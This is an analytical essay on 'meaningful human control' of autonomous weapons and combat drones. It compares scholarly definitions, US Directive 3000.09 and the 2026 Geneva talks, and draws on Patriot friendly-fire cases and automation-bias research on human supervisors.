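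The two-second consent is the hardest case to judge from outside, because the time alone doesn't show how much thought the pilot gave the decision. A pilot who has watched the contact for a minute, knows that it came from an enemy airfield and was expecting the request has already done the thinking. For a pilot who first hears of the contact when the request arrives, two seconds is barely enough to read it. Under nearly every account, the first pilot has control, while the second is just responding to a prompt. A log showing only that a human approved the shot would be the same in both cases. The two-second consent also falls short of Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, because software that selects one target and asks for approval is at level 3. If the drone offered several targets and let the pilot choose, it would meet the default at level 2, though a pilot in a hurry might not think any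 harder about the choice.

The accounts disagree most about the jammed link. Article 36, like Roff and Moyes, wants a new human decision for each attack, so the commander's approval covers the first attack at most. Horowitz and Scharre could accept the whole 20 minutes if the commander knew enough to judge in advance that the attacks would be lawful. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whether the commander has meaningful control depends on what the drone would do if an airliner strayed into the block, and on whether the commander knows this. What the drone would do is the most relevant question, but also the hardest to answer before a war.

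When Horowitz and Scharre wrote, at least 30 countries already had automated defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft. People control such a system by deciding when to switch it on, setting its rules and turning it off if circumstances change. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also want someone able to veto each shot. If an aircraft detects an incoming missile 5 kilometres away and the two close at 900 metres a second, that person has about five and a half seconds. If the aircraft is uninhabited and its link is jammed, nobody could veto a shot, and under a strict reading the aircraft would have to let the missile hit. That would be an odd result, because the rule is meant to protect people and the missile has nobody aboard. An exception for uninhabited targets, like the one Byrnes suggested, would avoid it.

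### Is the phrase too vague?

Many writers complain that the phrase is unclear. Ekelhof writes in a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre warned that it could become an "empty platitude", which would be worse than useless if governments thought that agreeing on it had solved something.

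The phrase is unclear partly because people don't specify what humans should control. In 2014, *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, noted that Article 36 had said "individual attacks" but that others were dropping those words. The phrase could then mean control over a weapon, over its functions of selecting and attacking targets, or over each attack. A drone that its operator can switch off at any time might satisfy the first reading but not the third. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*, even the original paper used the phrase inconsistently, first for a positive duty that the government should accept and soon afterwards as a test for which weapons to prohibit.

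Another objection is that "meaningful human control" adds nothing to existing law. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* points out that the law of war already obliges commanders to gather information about a target and a weapon's effects. This is a fair criticism of the information requirement, but Roff and Moyes have a good defence of the requirement for a fresh decision. Existing law depends on the word "attack". Autonomous weapons make it tempting to define that word so broadly that one decision covers a whole day's killing, and armed forces that did so could still claim to obey the law.

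Defenders of the phrase say its openness is deliberate. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" mainly as a placeholder for something governments have to negotiate, and they think critics who focus on the word have missed this. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this openness "constructive ambiguity". Diplomats with no technical training can understand the phrase. It also lets them set aside the question of what counts as an autonomous weapon, which they had been unable to settle, and discuss what people ought to do.

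The law of war also works with open terms. As Article 36 observed, nobody can explain exactly where harm to civilians becomes "excessive" under the proportionality rule. But commanders and lawyers have applied that rule to actual attacks for decades, and "meaningful" has no such history. The openness of "meaningful" was probably useful in 2013, when the aim was to get governments talking, but it is a poor guide for someone designing a drone today. The definitions mostly lead to the same conclusion about the long-range missile, which needed no new rule, but to different ones about the jammed link, the case an air force most needs settled before it writes the software.

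### Certification instead of control

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would drop the phrase. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argues that people who are under time pressure, overloaded with information and afraid for their lives cannot exercise meaningful control. She cites the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994, in which one official investigation found 130 human errors. She thinks that requiring more human control in such situations would lead to more of these mistakes.

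Her second example is a planned attack. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb went where its operators had sent it, but faulty maps had led them to the wrong coordinates, and a review failed to catch the error. Watching the bomb more closely would have been a poor safeguard, because the decision that mattered was the choice of target, made days or weeks earlier.

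Cummings therefore proposes "meaningful human certification" with two layers. People would first certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Separately, the manufacturer and the armed force would have to prove by rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people do in similar circumstances, and that it resists hacking. She would also end the protection from liability that American arms manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

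She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already passes the test when targets are fixed and well mapped. In 2019 no weapon came close to passing it for moving or unexpected targets, because machine vision was too unreliable. One program she describes could recognise a school bus on the road but not one lying on its side. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, but public trials of fighter software still leave out target identification.

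Under her scheme, the long-range missile and the automatic defence in the four cases would be acceptable if their test results were good enough. The two-second consent would count for little. The drone with the jammed link could fire if it had proved better than pilots at identifying fighters, and a pilot with a perfect link would have no special claim to decide instead.

Cummings's proposal is attractive because it would require evidence that a weapon makes fewer mistakes, which is presumably what the people underneath it care about, and because it puts the burden of proof on those who sell and buy the weapon. It is less of an alternative than she suggests, since Horowitz and Scharre already require testing, and Roff and Moyes make design their first layer of control. The difference is that she would let a good test result take the place of a person's decision.

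That step has two problems. First, nobody yet knows how to run the test, because, as Cummings herself says, engineers cannot predict when a vision program will misidentify something unfamiliar. An airliner's certificate stays useful for years because flying conditions do not adapt to defeat the design, but an enemy will study a certified drone for weaknesses its testers missed. Certification would therefore have to continue throughout the war, with somebody able to withdraw it in time. Second, a test can measure only errors. Anyone persuaded by the argument from dignity will not accept a certificate in place of a human decision, and Cummings's only reply is that humans kill the wrong people too. She concludes that meaningful human control is "illusory". Her examples support that for a frightened pilot with seconds to choose, but much less for a commander who has time to think and can still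 refuse.

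## The wording that states accept and reject

A government that accepts a rule on "human control" has to build its aircraft to fit the wording. That wording can determine whether a commander need only approve an attack before take-off, or whether somebody must still be able to stop the drone in the air. American policy would let an uncrewed fighter attack with its communications link cut, under conditions that depend mostly on who picked the target. No treaty deals with the question. In November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to work on rules, and left open whether the rules would be binding.

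### Directive 3000.09

The American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It binds the US armed forces but is not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons with autonomous functions allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

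The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping an ambiguous phrase from 2012 when it could have clarified it. CNAS (2023), the Washington think tank where Scharre worked, pointed out that the wording was unlikely to change because it had been central to the American position in UN talks for years.

In a 2018 paper for those talks, the United States explained that the word was meant to be flexible, and that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike has plenty of control but exercises hardly any judgement. That is a fair point, but a commander can also judge a situation carefully and have no influence over what the weapon does half an hour later.

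The definitions matter more in practice than the central phrase:

- An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if the operator can override it.
- A *semi-autonomous* one engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group. A type of aircraft is not.

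Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before it enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, that its designers have accounted for the risk to anything that is not a target, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Testing must include adaptive enemies who use realistic countermeasures, and no public trial of fighter software has come close to meeting that requirement.

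The Department of Defense asks that a weapon carry out its mission with an "acceptable" risk of hitting the wrong target, rather than the lowest possible risk. A later version of the software needs a new review if it differs substantially from the approved one. The Deputy Secretary can waive the whole process in cases of urgent military need.

It is hard to tell how strict the review is. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department still said little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons.

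### A drone that has lost its link

The directive does not explicitly require an armed drone to hold fire when it loses contact. Readers have to work out from the definitions whether a collaborative combat aircraft could fire.

Suppose a pilot has selected four enemy fighters flying together, and jamming then cuts the link to the drone. The drone may still attack those four. It is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon, so it does not need the senior review, and there is no fixed limit on how long after the pilot's choice it may fire. That could be a problem, because in five minutes a fighter flying at 250 metres a second can be anywhere within 75 kilometres, and the drone has to confirm that the four aircraft it finds are the ones the pilot chose.

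If the commander approves attacks on any enemy fighter in a block of sky for 20 minutes, the drone picks the target, which makes it an autonomous weapon. It would need the senior review, but the officials could approve it. After 20 minutes it would have to break off or get new instructions, and the jamming would block any new instructions. An aircraft with such a mode needs the review even if its pilots normally approve every shot, because the requirement covers weapons that can work with or without that approval.

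Self-defence is less clear. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review when they protect crewed aircraft from sudden or massed attacks, or when they protect uncrewed vehicles. A drone could therefore shoot down a missile heading for the F-22 that controls it. The exemption covers "materiel" targets, which plainly include missiles. An air force lawyer might argue that they also include an attacking fighter, even though it has a pilot on board.

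However, the exemption probably lapses if the link is cut. A supervised weapon must let its operator step in even after a failure, and the Department of Defense lists jamming among the causes of failure. If jamming cuts off the operator while the drone is still choosing targets, nobody is supervising it. A drone built to defend itself in those conditions would probably need the senior review, even if it fired only at missiles.

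The original directive (Department of Defense, 2012) used the same phrase about human judgement, but it also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text drops that sentence. I doubt the change is as large as it looks, since a weapon that chose new targets would no longer be semi-autonomous, but engineers now have to infer the rule from the glossary.

 

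The US Air Force is stricter in practice, since its current guidance has a pilot authorise every attack. The service chose this policy itself and could change it without breaching the directive.

### An update nobody has seen

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy.

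The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the military's use of AI, but it also calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone whose link is cut. If the Pentagon copied that definition into the directive and applied it literally, the new rule would be stricter about jammed drones than the old one. The Pentagon seems unlikely to do this, given what officials have asked for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries can do and what the US learned in its war with Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget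 of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US military doctrine, which says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That assurance describes current practice, so it need not contradict a doctrine about future war.

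Congress may write some limits into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill on 10 June that would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but add that operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or stop it. The bill would also require a fail-safe that restores manual control. Such a fail-safe would be very hard to build for a drone beyond the reach of any signal. The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought the Senate text's chances were uncertain.

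The definitions may need work too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole chain from sensor to shot as one weapon system. This matters for combat drones because one program might pick the target, a second assign it to a drone and a third fly the attack, so that no single program both selects and engages a target.

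The difference between "judgement" and "control" also arose in a commercial dispute. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, labelled the company a supply-chain risk (AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) gives both sides). Anthropic's rival OpenAI then reportedly agreed that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy "requires human control". That promise may exclude very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement rather than control.

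### Judgement, control and care

The international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draw up "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. The group's Dutch chair circulated a draft and kept revising it.

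The draft's key phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", was a compromise. "Judgement" came from the American side and "control" from the states and campaigners who wanted a treaty, while "context-appropriate" let the required amount vary with the weapon and the place. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed negotiating a treaty on "meaningful human control" in 2018. In consultations early in 2026, one delegation still wanted to prohibit any weapon that did not allow for either meaningful control or the draft's version of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

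In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, the campaign reported that the number had passed 70, including 66 members of the treaty (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

The United States would not accept the word "control" and in March 2026 proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians. Varella (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for a ban, gives this account in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. She records that some delegations rejected the term "control" because existing humanitarian law does not contain it. Pakistan replied that the test should be whether the safeguards meet present dangers, even if the wording is new.

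Pakistan had the stronger argument in that exchange. If a new rule could use only words already in the law, there would be little reason to write one, and the treaty's own protocol on blinding lasers banned something that no earlier treaty had named. The more serious American objection, that a person can have control without using judgement, is a reason to require both, as the draft did.

Russia and Israel resisted for overlapping reasons. Russia regards "meaningful human control" as a political slogan, and has long argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Israel, like the United States, prefers to speak of judgement, and has argued that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. All three have advanced weapons programmes that a strict rule might restrict, though this does not make their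 arguments wrong.

The table shows what each phrase would probably require of a commander who sends out a drone that may lose its link. The last column is inference, since no court has interpreted any of these phrases.

| Wording | Main supporters | What the commander would need |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | United States, in its own policy | A considered decision before launch |
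| Good faith human judgement and care | United States, in Geneva | An honest and careful decision before launch |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The chair's draft and more than 70 states | A considered decision, plus limits that still hold after the link fails |
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and some states | Limits tight enough to settle what the drone attacks, and perhaps a way to stop it |

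"Good faith" shifts attention from the weapon to the user's state of mind. Suppose a commander has read the test reports and sincerely but wrongly believes that a drone can recognise airliners. That commander acted in good faith and with care. Whether anyone had control of the drone is a separate question, which would not arise under the American wording.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

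Strict wording on control has no effect on a weapon that falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Governments' definitions differ so much that the same drone can be an autonomous weapon under the US definition but not under China's.

| Source | An autonomous weapon is one that | A drone that may attack any enemy fighter in a block of sky |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | Covered |
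| Red Cross | Selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, when its sensors match something to a general profile | Covered |
| China, 2018 | Is lethal, has no human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and teaches itself beyond what people expect | Not covered |
| Russia, 2018 | Is an uncrewed device, other than a munition, that carries out missions with no operator involved | Arguable |
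| UK, 2011 | Understands a commander's higher-level intent | Not covered |

China's definition is by far the narrowest in practice, because a weapon must have all five features at once. A drone falls outside it if a working recall signal can stop it, or if it can tell fighters from airliners and so is not indiscriminate. No air force would want a weapon that met the whole description. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons and still build every uncrewed fighter now planned anywhere. In 2018 it supported a ban on their use, though not on their development. In 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, with much the same five features, and "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. The second category includes ordinary combat drones, which states could keep.

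The British definition comes from the same Ministry of Defence document that Article 36 criticised in 2013. The definition applied the word "autonomous" only to machines that understand a situation as well as a person does, so a minister could truthfully promise that Britain had no plans for autonomous weapons while the armed forces bought drones that picked their own targets. The government has since stopped relying on that definition. In 2022 it said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement", which could mean either supervision in real time or limits set in advance. The second option would cover the jammed drone if somebody had set its limits. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt an official definition, but the government declined.

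The Red Cross has the widest definition here, which covers the Phalanx gun and the Harpy as well as future fighters. It would prohibit only some of these weapons and restrict the rest, so a wide definition need not mean a wide ban. The American definition is nearly as wide, and senior officials review the weapons it covers. A narrow definition is more convenient for a government because a weapon outside it faces neither a ban nor a review.

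### September and November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in the United Nations record of a preparatory meeting. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is roughly the treaty's whole membership, so the figure shows that no state blocked the report, not that 128 governments want a new treaty. The text was not public at the time, and accounts of the deal don't make clear whether it kept the word "control". Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" in which delegations deleted whatever anyone disliked.

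Shortly before the existing treaty's members met for their five-yearly Review Conference, Human Rights Watch noted in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that the report contained elements that could serve as the basis for a new treaty. Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, and most governments supported them. The UN General Assembly had called in 2025 for the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees went further and supported a call to negotiate.

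The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November and settled for a weaker mandate. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian account that draws on the Guardian, blames Russia for dragging out the talks and adds that the United States did not support binding rules either.

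Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable. After more than a decade of discussion, governments have agreed for the first time to draft a text. But the states that objected in November can object again in 2028, and a protocol would bind only the countries that join it.

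Governments that want a stronger text could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks. In the 1990s, many governments thought the landmine rules produced under the same treaty were too weak, and a group of states wrote a complete ban outside it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made that way could include the phrase "meaningful human control" without American or Russian agreement. But the countries building most of the aircraft probably wouldn't sign it, just as the United States, Russia and China still haven't signed the landmine ban.

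## Whether a person can supervise a fight at machine speed

A supervisor who approves shots as fast as a machine requests them may not be judging them at all, but stopping to judge each one may lose the fight. The problem is worst at close range, where the supervisor has to make any real judgement before the fight starts. The best evidence comes from ground-based air defence, where for more than 40 years people have supervised weapons that can choose a target and fire. Their record as supervisors is worrying, though lack of time was not always the problem.

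### Two shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer sorts the objects on its radar into types and shows the operators a symbol for each. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded skies where objects are much easier to misidentify. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to trust it far more after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles.

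On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, it appeared on a Patriot crew's display as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried it electronically and got no friendly reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

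The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it, because it covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification system that every coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that a computer decided to fire.

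A minute is much longer than a pilot's quarter-second reaction, but the crew used it badly because they had too little information and had been trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody readied a launcher. On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

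There are two accounts of how it happened. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that the system labelled a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers made it fire. The interceptor found White's aircraft while searching for the nonexistent missile.

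The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a US Central Command summary in which more people made the mistake. One battery mistook the jet for a missile, and the headquarters agreed. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same error. Each group's report made the others more confident, and the headquarters ordered two missiles launched.

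Adding another human step did not add another independent judgement, whichever account is right. By Hawley's account, nobody decided to fire, and the extra safeguard itself caused the system to fire. By Central Command's, three groups made the same mistake because each took the others' error as confirmation. Hawley led the Army's later study of the human failures and gives a more detailed explanation, but he published it 14 years after the event.

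American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion and hit friendly aircraft in two of them, a rate of 18 per cent. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. The panel also reports that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and stopped at least eight. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very small chance of error per flight was likely to kill somebody. The panel wanted operators to have more control.

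After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. The rule was meant to prevent careless approval, but it made Patriot too slow for its main job of stopping ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can get permission to fire. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that.

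### Control in name only

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that automation has already taken much of the meaning out of human control. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and looked closely at four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They call control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators often lack the time and understanding to deliberate, and armed forces have come to expect less of them as machines have taken over small tasks one by one. This lower expectation became normal through use, without any government announcing it as policy, while diplomats in Geneva debated human control as though it were a matter for future weapons.

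Hawley's experience supports them. For about 20 years American air defences had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody clearly defined. He writes that in practice developers and users thought a "warm body" at the controls was enough to meet it.

Bode and Watts would require three things of an operator, as well as the ability to abort an attack:

- knowing how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong;
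- understanding the situation around the target;
- being able to question the machine's conclusion instead of simply trusting it.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had none of these. The list is a more useful test than whether a person pressed the button, because an air force can check each item before a war.

The argument is weaker as an account of the effects of automation alone. One of Bode and Watts's four cases is the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in January 2020. The air defence crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar, could not reach their superiors, and had heard that cruise missiles were on the way. Bode and Watts suspect that the system was in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have misidentified it. If so, the mistake was made by a frightened crew, and automation contributed little to it.

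They also chose cases that ended in disaster, and such cases cannot show how often supervision works. When an operator rightly refuses to fire, there is no wreckage and usually no public record. Their cases are strong evidence that human approval can be a mere formality, but not that it usually is.

People with more direct control make similar mistakes. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American Super Hornets within about a minute, hitting one and missing the other, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness". The Navy blamed poor joint training and crew members who did not challenge one another forcefully enough.

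On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed this to Kuwaiti air defences. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, which The War Zone could not confirm. If that report is correct, a human pilot misidentified all three friendly aircraft.

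### Why supervisors stop checking

People are bad at vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long period. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the jumps. An American general described this problem in Patriot crews to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

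Automation bias is a separate problem that can affect even people who are fully alert. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, defines it as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor poorly and do what the machine recommends.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed both effects of this bias in an experiment published in 1999. Students watched gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about two times in three, although accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it. Trained crews may behave differently from students in a laboratory, but Patriot crews' training also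 encouraged them to rely on automation.

More recent work suggests that the amount of automation matters. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave people a simulated air traffic control task with either more or less automated help in spotting aircraft on conflicting paths. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people who had been getting less help stepped in faster. This is a reason to leave a drone's supervisor some of the work of identifying targets, even if software could do all of it.

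Over-trust is also a natural response to software that is usually right. Suppose a drone's software sends 1,000 requests to fire, of which 10 are mistakes. A supervisor who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time. A supervisor who checks carefully might catch eight of the mistakes but also refuse 20 good shots, making 22 errors instead of 10. To a commander who counts lost opportunities, the careful supervisor looks worse, despite saving eight friendly or civilian aircraft. An air force that rewards kills and speed will tend to get supervisors who approve everything.

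### How many aircraft one person can direct

Patriot operators had no other job, but the pilot of a crewed fighter would have to supervise drones while flying and trying to stay alive. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) describes a warning from Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, that designers must not let the drones overwhelm the pilots directing them. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* reports growing evidence that tablets, an obvious early way to send commands from a cockpit, add to the burden.

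Researchers estimate the number of drones one person can control with a measure called fan-out, which *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, uses as background. In its simplest form:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a drone keeps working usefully on one set of instructions, and interaction time is how long a person spends giving them. A drone that needs 10 seconds of attention every minute has a fan-out of six, meaning one person could control six such drones.

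The pilot could handle six drones only if their requests arrived at even intervals. In a fight the requests would bunch together, and some would have to wait. The table uses standard queueing theory and assumes that requests arrive at random, that each drone sends one a minute on average, and that the pilot spends 10 seconds judging each request.

| Drones | Share of the pilot's time | Average wait before the pilot starts | Average time to an answer |
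|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2.5 s | 12.5 s |
| 3 | 50% | 5 s | 15 s |
| 4 | 67% | 10 s | 20 s |
| 5 | 83% | 25 s | 35 s |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A fifth drone adds 15 seconds to the average time it takes to get an answer, a third of the 45 seconds a missile takes to fly 40 kilometres. The pilot could nearly eliminate the queue by spending two seconds on each request instead of ten. With five drones, requests would then wait about a fifth of a second on average, but the pilot would probably exercise very little judgement.

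Trials support only small numbers of aircraft per pilot. In a Florida test reported in July 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones, according to Aviation News' *F-15E and F-16C Fighters Successfully Control Four XQ-58A Drones* (2025). Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a study in which pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations. That research is about civil work such as fighting wildfires, where no enemy shoots at the pilot or disguises targets.

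One person can supervise more aircraft if they oversee the mission rather than each aircraft. According to *GURU* (2026), a design proposal for automated engineering and operations, DARPA's CODE programme had one commander supervise several cooperating drones, and some trials ran without communications or GPS. Software handled the coordination, so this is weak evidence that one person could judge several separate attacks.

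The biggest gap in the evidence is how often people make errors when supervising drones. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) sets out a way to measure one kind of error. Volunteers watch seven-second clips of drone swarms of different sizes. In each clip one drone vanishes, and they report its colour and how hard the task felt. This measures how well people keep track of their own drones, but a pilot who does that perfectly can still approve an attack on the wrong aircraft. Chan and colleagues point out that no operational data yet exist for the next generation of fighters, which the Air Force expects to work with drones. Two to four drones is a reasonable guess for how many a pilot can direct, but there is no public error rate for approving lethal attacks by even one.

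### The moral crumple zone

A person in this position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an accident with a highly automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator may protect the system and its designers by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over what the system did.

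The F/A-18 case partly fits. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board knew by then that the target was an F/A-18, whereas the officer had seconds to doubt a system that the Army had taught everyone to trust. He thought the causes went back years, to decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

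But a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted in White's case. White's father, an Air Force veteran, said he did not hold the "young men responsible". In the Tornado case, investigators found no negligence and nobody was disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). As with the Black Hawks in 1994, the more obvious problem was that no one was held responsible. Iran's response in 2020 was closer to Elish's pattern, since a senior commander said any mistake "was made by one of our members".

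Both outcomes are bad, and requiring a pilot to approve each shot could produce either. It would be fairer if the log recorded the approval, what the display showed, how long the pilot had to decide and how many other requests were waiting. Investigators could then also ask who decided to give one person five drones.

### Ways to make supervision real

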